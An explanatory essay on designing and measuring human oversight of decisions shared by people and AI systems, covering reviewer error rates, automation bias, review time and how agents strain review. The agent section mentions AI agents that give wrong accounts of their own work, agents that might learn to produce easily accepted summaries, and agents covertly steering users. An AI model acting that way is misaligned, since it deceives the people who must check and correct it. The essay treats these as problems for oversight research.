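# Designing and measuring oversight of decisions made jointly by people and AI

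## How people and AI share decisions

Employers, hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, what a scan shows, who can borrow and who qualifies for a benefit. Often a person takes part too. A decision is joint when its outcome depends on both the AI system's output and the person's action. Oversight means monitoring such a decision process and intervening in it to prevent or correct harm. The law often relies on oversight, and so do the organisations that buy these systems, but a person can take part in the process without affecting the result.

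*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed example from hiring. An applicant records video answers to interview questions. One piece of software transcribes the speech. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers, scores the applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager looks at the score and decides whom to invite to an in-person interview. The manager has had some training in reading the scores, may ignore them, and is accountable to a group leader for finishing the task quickly.

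Now suppose the applicant has a poor microphone and grew up speaking a language other than English. The scoring software works from a garbled transcript and gives a suitable applicant a low score. The manager can't tell from the score alone that anything went wrong. To correct the mistake, the manager has to notice a warning about transcription errors or play the recording, and then assess the applicant afresh.

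Whether anyone reviews each case properly depends a good deal on volume. In *Key findings*, from its report on automated recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a manager might cope. The software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review them all, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager clicks on each rejection, but the software has in effect already decided it. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter, perhaps using the same product, who goes through every candidate's score and answers, weighs them against other material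 such as CVs, and only then decides.

### The basic terms

The manager in these examples is a reviewer, a person who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it. Inviting an applicant the software scored low is an override, a decision to depart from the AI output. Rejecting the red candidates after a glance is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without considering whether they are right.

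Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of an alert, when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. It can affect even people who are paying attention. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint bleed but dismiss it because the software highlighted nothing. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose evenly across racial groups when they worked alone. When they saw recommendations from a racially biased AI, they picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

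Judging any of these outputs wrong requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a case, established independently of the AI and the reviewer. For a scan, a later test or a panel of experts may supply it. Ground truth is harder to get in hiring, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job.

There is fair agreement that oversight is meant to improve outcomes. Gaube and colleagues assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Both definitions are harder to meet than checklist compliance, which means showing that the required steps and documents exist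 without showing that they work. The employer in the red, amber and green case could show this kind of compliance by producing a training record and a named manager for every rejection.

### Who does what

The most familiar arrangement is advice, in which the AI recommends and a person decides. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied a version of it at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. A recruiter who opens a vacancy first sees a list of candidates an algorithm has picked from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can use or skip the list before searching the database by hand, and remains responsible for everyone the firm contacts.

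When an AI system advises a person, the person has the difficult job of telling good recommendations from bad ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the procedure itself and proposes an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case without seeing each other's answer, and a second person decides when they disagree. The second person often sides with the AI when it is right, whereas people who receive correct advice that contradicts their own view follow it too rarely.

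Under a veto arrangement, the AI decides and a person can stop or reverse the decision. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces. At one level, the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. Under a veto, the decision takes effect if the person does nothing, whereas advice has no effect until someone acts on it. In some systems, people can only correct the decision afterwards. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives automated credit lending and fraud detection as examples.

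Formal authority to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisors could change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

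A third possibility is for the AI to handle routine cases and pass the rest to a person. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The system can assign each case at the outset to whichever of the two is likely to do better, perhaps with a limit on how often it may choose the person. Or the AI can answer first, and an expert reviews the answer if its confidence score is low. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that should hand over a claim when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway, unless its designers have built in a way to defer.

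When an AI passes only the cases it finds hard to people, nobody reviews its confident mistakes. The gain from passing them on may also be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test with more than 420 participants, which used confidence scores to choose between the AI's answer and the human one for each item. The combination beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. The AI was wrong and the human judgement right on only 8.9% of the items, which limited how much even perfect routing could help.

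Finally, one person can supervise many automated decisions at once. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), such a supervisor usually just observes, and intervenes when the system reports an anomaly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reviewing aggregate performance scales, but detects harm to individuals late. It can also reveal patterns that a reviewer of single cases would miss. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, a technician who tracks scores by subgroup could notice that applicants with a different first language score lower as a group, which a manager looking at one file could not see. This arrangement matters more as AI agents spread. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes agents that turn a user's goal into a plan and carry out many steps across websites, files and other software. The main methods of oversight it describes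 are auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it.

Real workplaces mix these arrangements and can shift from one to another without anyone deciding to. In the ICO's case study, the AI's formal role was to advise the manager. In practice, its decisions on the red candidates stood unless the manager vetoed them, which the manager rarely did.

Much of the literature classifies these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop". In a common version, used by Kaya and Bogers, a person in the loop influences every decision, a person on the loop monitors and interferes as needed, and a person out of the loop has no part in the operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the loop terms are still used loosely. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, the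 human "on the loop" is an expert who reviews and may correct particular outputs. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* applies the same label to an email spam filter. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that placing a human in, on or next to the loop tells a reader little about who controls what, and that seems right. It is more useful to ask what happens if the person does nothing and which cases the person sees.

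Designers can aim for a lot of both automation and human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the two as separate dimensions and criticises the ten-level scale for building in a trade-off between them.

The differences between arrangements also limit how far findings from one apply to another. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" and found that the term covered five distinct kinds of team. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over freely from one kind to another.

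### Two benchmarks

At a minimum, a joint decision process should perform no worse than the person working alone. This comparison shows what the AI adds. A more demanding benchmark is that the joint process should outperform the AI working alone, and this comparison shows what the person adds.

A joint process can be more accurate than people working alone and still less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed several clinical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI output, and then gave a final answer. In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. The radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final answers were right 77% of the time. A hospital that only compared its radiologists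 with and without the AI would see a small improvement and miss that the AI alone was more accurate.

Of 1,548 AI outputs, 306 were wrong, and the radiologists' final answers corrected 203 of them. Their catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, was therefore 66%. But they also replaced 249 of the 1,242 correct outputs with wrong answers, a false override rate of 20%, so they introduced 46 more errors than they corrected. Automation bias contributed little, since the radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI output only 21 times. In 238 cases, they kept their own initial wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

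Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, with a real AI system, passed both benchmarks.

| Study (Campagner and colleagues) | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Override rate | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 29% | 66% | 20% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 28% | 86% | 11% |

The X-ray study used only 12 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Both groups overrode the AI in slightly under 30% of cases, but one group made the AI's results worse while the other made them much better. An override rate measures only how often reviewers disagree with the AI, so evaluators also need ground truth to tell whether the reviewers were right to disagree.

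The knee pattern is closer to the average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and pool 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone, which is a slightly stricter test than beating the AI. The same team's earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), dealt mostly with older kinds of AI and found a shortfall of 0.23 on the same test. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular hospital or employer will fare. Only 171 of the effects in the 2026 analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

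Joint decisions can be compared with those made by people or AI alone on fairness as well as accuracy. Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness at Jobindex by comparing how often candidates of each gender were selected, after accounting for qualifications. Recruiters working by hand produced fairer lists than the algorithm, and recruiters who started with the algorithm's list and then did their own search produced the fairest lists. However, the recruiters chose when to use the algorithm's list, so the jobs in each group may have differed from the start.

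Jobindex could not measure whether its recruiters found the right people, because it does not know which candidates got the jobs, and about 71% of the 1.3 million it contacted never replied. Most organisations are probably in a similar position. They can count scores, clicks and overrides, but their logs record a considered approval and an automatic one in the same way. A person may therefore improve outcomes without the records being able to prove it. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that organisations measure their AI systems closely but largely take the people who work with them on trust.

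## When a human reviewer improves the result

To improve the result, a human reviewer has to be able to intervene and pick the right cases. Accuracy stays the same if the reviewer never changes an AI output, and it falls if they change outputs that were correct.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to name four conditions a person must meet to reduce an AI system's risks.

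A human reviewer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what its outputs lead to. Someone who can only watch lacks this power, as does someone with "pseudo-options", which appear to influence the system but make no difference. Examples are a broken stop button and the chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Even a working override button gives no power if it is available for only a split second. How much power the reviewer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

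Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. For example, a hiring manager may have full power to invite an applicant with a low score, but will see no reason to do so if nothing shows that the score was based on a garbled transcript.

The person also needs self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep or the job itself can undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

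Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use overrides to push down highly ranked applicants of colour. Ordinary working conditions can also interfere. A manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates may face conflicting duties, and a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

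Several conditions can fail at once. Client advisors in Poland lacked the time and guidance to judge when to override, and those whose managers forbade overrides also lacked causal power.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and is effective if they also have fitting intentions. A named overseer who lacks any of the first three therefore isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent a harm. The organisation may still blame them, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and employers.

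Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on context. Their conditions help to work out why oversight failed, but a hospital can't use them to tell whether its radiologists correct more errors than they introduce.

### Who watches what

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In their radiology example, the task layer contains an AI tool that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans, the clinicians who use it to make a diagnosis, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for declining AI performance, the software that supports them, and the time the hospital allows for the job. One person can work in both layers, as when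 a radiologist corrects an output and reports a pattern of similar mistakes.

The framework further divides oversight by what the overseer can change. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the AI, the task or the organisation, for example by retraining a model whose performance has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining.

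These kinds of oversight depend on one another. If the radiologist has no way to reach the people who maintain the model, the hospital may correct the same mistake patient after patient. Responsibilities can also overlap too much. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

They also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In handover, the least demanding, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person has to find bad outputs. In synergy, the most demanding, the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones, so that oversight also limits the errors people introduce.

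### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task with signal detection theory, a framework for judgements made on imperfect evidence. The reviewer has to distinguish the "signal", an error in the AI's output, from the "noise" of correct outputs that look odd.

Signal detection theory separates two influences on a reviewer's performance, sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the standard version, it is the distance between the average evidence of error for wrong outputs and for right ones, measured in standard deviations and written d′. When d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart. Response bias is how much evidence the reviewer requires before overriding an output. A reviewer who requires less evidence will have a higher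 catch rate but also a higher false override rate. Raising the catch rate without raising the false override rate requires better sensitivity.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often fail to separate how well people distinguish between cases from how much evidence they require before flagging one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the example of two forensic analysts who use different AI systems to identify suspects from thousands of digital files. The systems may produce equal accuracy while leading one analyst to demand more evidence than the other. That analyst would miss more guilty people, while the other would flag more innocent ones.

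Sensitivity depends partly on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues note that a cue has to be available, and that the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A confidence score buried in a log does not meet the first condition. Detecting unfairness also requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first, as Langer and colleagues point out.

### The break-even point

Whether review reduces errors depends on three rates. Let p be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. Out of all cases, the reviewer fixes a share p × d and spoils a share (1 − p) × f. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only if

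p × d > (1 − p) × f.

If an AI decides 10,000 cases and is wrong in 2% of them, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors corrects 120. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 294 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 374. The reviewer would break even at a false override rate of about 1.2%.

Even if this reviewer caught all 200 errors, they would still make the result worse by adding 294 new ones. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a small rate of unnecessary changes introduces many errors.

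The same ratio sets the best threshold for overriding. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the threshold as a likelihood ratio chosen to maximise the expected payoff. If overriding a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, and 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right.

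In the standard model, a catch rate of 60% with a false override rate of 3% implies a d′ of about 2.1. If the reviewer keeps that sensitivity but requires much stronger evidence before overriding, so that the false override rate drops to 0.2%, the catch rate falls to about 23%. The reviewer now fixes 46 errors and adds 20, leaving 174. An employer who judged reviewers by catch rate alone would still prefer the reviewer with the 60% catch rate, who left 374 errors.

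A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the original reviewer would fix 600 errors and add 270, cutting the total from 1,000 to 670. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%, that reviewer adds more errors than they fix. A software upgrade could therefore make useful review harmful, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes doctors who are right 80% of the time checking an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no, the doctors always substitute their own answer, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then in 1,000 cases they correct 80 errors and introduce 180. To do better, they need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from diagnosis. The radiologists in the knee study didn't do this well enough. Given their catch rate,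 they needed a false override rate below about 16% to improve the result, but theirs was 20%.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If leaving an AI error in place costs k times as much as introducing a new one, the condition becomes

k × p × d > (1 − p) × f.

In the 10,000 cases, the original reviewer reduces total harm once an uncorrected error is more than 2.45 times as harmful as a new one (k > 2.45). At k = 10, errors do 2,000 units of harm without review and 1,094 with it, and the reviewer could wrongly change up to 12% of correct outputs before review did net harm. If new errors are twice as harmful as uncorrected ones, review raises the total from 200 units to 668.

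A single value of k can hide important differences between types of output. On a head scan, wrongly overriding "no bleed" leads to unnecessary tests, while wrongly overriding "bleed" may leave a patient untreated. A hospital should therefore calculate the rates separately for each type of output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise finds that the best reviewer uses two thresholds, and needs less evidence to conclude that something is wrong when the system has raised an alert.

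These calculations cover only errors. A reviewer may also explain a decision or give the affected person someone to argue with, and an organisation may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for these benefits.

### How much time there is

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer with 50 cases can spend 9.6 minutes on each. With 500 cases, there are 58 seconds for each.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search to estimate how much review time matters. The catch rate after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, as in the paper's worked example, the reviewer catches 85% of errors in 9.6 minutes but only 17% in 58 seconds. For an AI with a 2% error rate, that reduction in review time lowers the break-even false override rate from 1.7% to 0.36%. Real tasks will have different search times, and the curve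 may have a different shape.

Checking an AI's work stops being worth the time once its error rate is low enough. In Lijo's model, that happens at an error rate of about 0.85% if an error that gets through takes ten hours to deal with and one caught in time takes ten minutes. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI is that good would take 352 checked cases in a row without an error.

People may stop checking long before they have such evidence. Lijo tested how misplaced trust affected an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. With the true error rate in its instructions, the reviewer missed no errors. When Lijo understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and missed an error in 22.5% of drafts. The experiment isolates the effect of a false belief about accuracy, but it is not direct evidence about people.

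Reviewers may also have good reasons to skip some checks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team in which time spent on one output delays everything behind it. As the queue grows, the best policy is to check only outputs that look riskier. In one calculation, an increase in risky outputs made the queue longer and raised the chance of error at which checking was worthwhile from 11% to 33%. Missed errors also create extra work later. In another calculation, AI reduced the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but made waits longer at low and moderate workloads, because a few tasks needed lengthy repairs.

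*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when volume persistently exceeds capacity, and recommends limiting what enters the queue. But if an AI judges the content to decide what enters, its errors affect the selection, and if people do this, they use up the time the limit was meant to save.

### Four designs compared

One reviewer checking 500 cases a day would take 20 working days to check all 10,000. The table compares ways to spend those days. It uses Lijo's search curve and assumes that the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs they check, however fast they work.

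| Use of the 20 days | Time per case checked | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Check all 10,000 | 58 seconds | 35 | 98 | 263 |
| Check 1,000 at random | 9.6 minutes | 17 | 10 | 193 |
| Check 1,000 that contain 80 of the errors | 9.6 minutes | 68 | 9 | 141 |

Reviewing every case gives a person a chance to catch any error, including one the AI made with full confidence. Quick review of every case is the worst option in the table. Spending 9.6 minutes on each case would leave 127 errors, the fewest so far, but take 200 days. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Case-by-case review can also miss patterns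 that show up only across many files.

Reviewing only the uncertain cases leaves more time for the ones most likely to be wrong. But with the numbers above, checking a tenth of the cases slowly fixes more errors than checking all of them quickly only if that tenth contains more than about a fifth of the errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

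*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people, although it still lets the AI's confident mistakes through. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing.

Having a person read each case independently, with an adjudicator to settle disagreements between that reader and the AI, can catch some of the AI's errors. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no, the reader is right 90% of the time, and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The reader and the AI would disagree on 1,160 of the 10,000 cases, and the AI would be wrong in 180 of those. The AI's error rate in the cases the adjudicator sees would therefore be 16%, compared with 2% overall. With the same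 60% catch rate and 3% false override rate that raised errors from 200 to 374, the adjudicator would reduce them to 121.

That estimate is probably optimistic, since disputed cases tend to be harder. The design also requires a full human judgement of every case, and it misses the 20 errors the reader and the AI share. They will share more errors if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to study overlap between the information a person has and the information an AI has. When both have relied on the same information, such as the same test results, people often treat the AI's answer as separate evidence and so count that information twice. With little overlap, they still benefit from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse. With a lot of overlap,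 the best choice in the model is to leave the decision entirely to the person or, if the AI is good enough, entirely to the AI. Reading independently prevents the double counting but can't supply information that both readers lack.

The power to stop the whole system is for faults that affect many cases at once. If a bad update raised the AI's error rate from 2% to 10%, the AI would make 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer who caught 60% of them would miss 400. Stopping the system immediately would prevent all 1,000, but it helps only if whoever takes over makes fewer errors. A partial stop may be enough. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions.

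The power to stop a system does little about isolated mistakes, such as one garbled interview. It also comes too late to prevent harm done before someone notices the fault, and a person who uses it too readily will interrupt a service that works. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches and rollbacks will be reliable for AI agents, which may act too quickly for people to follow, in unfamiliar situations, or in ways nobody can undo.

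### Agents that are hard to review

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents impedes review. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent keeps asking them for permission. After enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An agent also produces plans, reasoning, commands to other software and results faster than a person can assess them. The relevant details may be scattered or disappear, and the agent's account of its own work may be wrong. A user can therefore be asked to approve every step and still not know enough to decide well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for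 evidence that would expose a fault.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make later systems harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired users accept. They present this as a possibility and do not measure it. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need.

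Its remedies include having users record their own view before they see the agent's, limiting what the agent may do without permission, grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. These measures would let people spend more time on fewer decisions, though some would slow the agent down and users may dislike them.

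One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a longer plan. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that these can help, but that tired users may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. Their case is strongest where the agent's speed and output clearly exceed what one person can check. It is weaker for agents that take a few reversible steps and then wait, which are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

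## Whether people and AI systems should meet the same standard

An organisation needs error rates for both the reviewer and the AI to tell whether review helps. David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, wants organisations to hold both to the same standard.

### Hardoon's argument

His example, from an April 2026 opinion article, is a call centre where AI voice agents and human operators handle the same calls. For the AI, the company requires full transcripts, real-time detection of changes in its behaviour ("drift detection"), and a switch to shut it off. It judges the operators from periodic samples of their work and their supervisors' opinions. When the AI passes too many calls to the operators, who then become tired and inconsistent, managers treat this as a minor operational problem instead of a failure of governance.

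Hardoon then borrows from control engineering, where a controller is anything that responds to the state of a process to keep it on course, as a thermostat does with temperature. Operators and AI agents are both fallible controllers, and they work in the same feedback loop because a call that one handles badly may come to the other next. Hardoon concludes that safety depends on the properties of the loop, and that organisations should judge people, AI systems and combinations of them by the same measurable properties. He names observability, controllability, stability, robustness and performance without defining them, but all five have fairly settled meanings in engineering.

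Observability is how well someone can infer a system's condition from what they can measure. Transcripts show what the AI told callers. An operator's tiredness is harder to see, though slower answers and more mistakes late in a shift may be signs of it.

Controllability is how far someone can steer the system to where it should be. A stop switch gives a manager crude control. A manager who can also slow the transfers, bring in more staff or restore last week's software has more control. Recording calls gives no control by itself. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that rules requiring "human oversight" may entrench vague ideas of oversight and control.

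In a stable loop, a disturbance dies away instead of growing. Suppose the AI passes 1,000 new calls a day to operators who can handle 1,200. If 10% of the people they speak to ring back because they got a poor answer, the operators' load settles at about 1,111 calls a day. If fatigue raises that share to 30%, they can't keep up, and the backlog grows by 160 calls a day, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same.

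A robust loop keeps working when conditions change, for example when a power cut triples the number of calls. Performance is how well the loop does its job, which for a call centre means giving callers correct answers in a reasonable time. An organisation needs to look at all of these properties together, since a call centre that hung up on every third caller might have a very stable queue but would perform badly.

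To apply the same standard to people, Hardoon proposes real-time fatigue monitoring, like the drowsiness detection in modern cars, along with bias audits, quantitative risk scores and limits on authority. He also wants liability and insurance rules to price human risk the same way as AI risk. He expects unions to resist and accepts that some people would find the measures dehumanising.

### How well the premises hold

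The article cites no data on call centres or regulation, and its claim that nearly every framework assumes people are reliable is only partly right. Regulators do rely heavily on people. Nanda Min Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes them as having "instinctively" turned to human beings to manage AI's risks. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that new laws in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere increasingly hold individuals accountable for overseeing AI decisions.

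But some of these laws recognise that overseers make mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias, but says legislators and standards bodies will probably be reluctant to accept the cost. Hardoon could more accurately complain that the law acknowledges human error without requiring anyone to measure it.

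Some recent proposals do call for examining the person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns decisions that AI developers hand over to their own AI agents, recommends that companies disclose how they make sure the staff who approve critical decisions can form their own judgement. It cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) similarly recommends that courts explain both how an AI system works and how they use it. Psychologists have found that mock jurors who see a label such as "high risk" greatly overestimate the probability it represents.

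Hardoon also overstates how closely organisations examine AI. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, observed that public agencies often treated AI systems as routine operational purchases that didn't need ministerial approval. Companies may also have plenty of paperwork about their AI systems but still lack control over them. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, considers usage policies, approval workflows and audit trails necessary but doubts that they are enough.

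Software sometimes faces a lower standard than people do. In Britain's Post Office scandal, institutions trusted a computer system over the people it implicated. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites research in which sexist decisions by recruitment software made people less angry than the same decisions by human recruiters.

People also work under controls. Hardoon himself lists law, professional norms and workplace hierarchies, and many call centres record their operators' calls. Some evidence also supports trusting people. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That is a good record, but it leaves out any AI errors they accepted.

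### The debate over explanations

Philosophers have spent longer debating the narrower question of whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions more fully than people do. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a stricter rule for AI is usually unjustified. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if this made the systems somewhat less accurate.

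People in those fields can't meet such a standard either. A loan officer may simply like the look of an applicant and find a financial reason afterwards. According to a review that Zerilli and colleagues cite, prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. Higher courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility.

When people do give reasons, they mention their beliefs and aims, and they aren't generally expected to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of explanation from AI. For instance, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if at most 10% of her driving had been at night.

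They would match the level of scrutiny to the stakes. In parole decisions or medical screening, both people and machines should have their actual performance checked periodically. For a system that recommends films, it may be enough to check credentials beforehand, such as a certificate for the software.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that everyday reasons can omit what matters most. On Lion Air Flight 610, an automated system on a Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the crash killed 189 people. An everyday explanation is that the system falsely "believed" the plane was climbing, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design much more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue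 that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, which justifies a stricter default for algorithms. They add that some image-recognition systems combine pixels in ways that match no human concept, so an explanation in everyday terms may be wrong.

This is a strong reason to inspect AI in ways that are impossible with people, but it does not settle whether regulators should tolerate more deaths from pilots' errors than from software faults.

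In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill (2024) argues that requiring more transparency from AI than from people is not a double standard. Hill would judge both by the same test, which is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. Human failings are familiar because people's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals, so they may discriminate in new ways or fulfil their instructions in ways nobody intended. A new kind of human as unpredictable as AI would fail the test too. Hill probably overstates how alike people are, but an organisation does have reason to want more evidence about a decision-maker whose mistakes it can't anticipate.

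People can also explain themselves, though not always accurately. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

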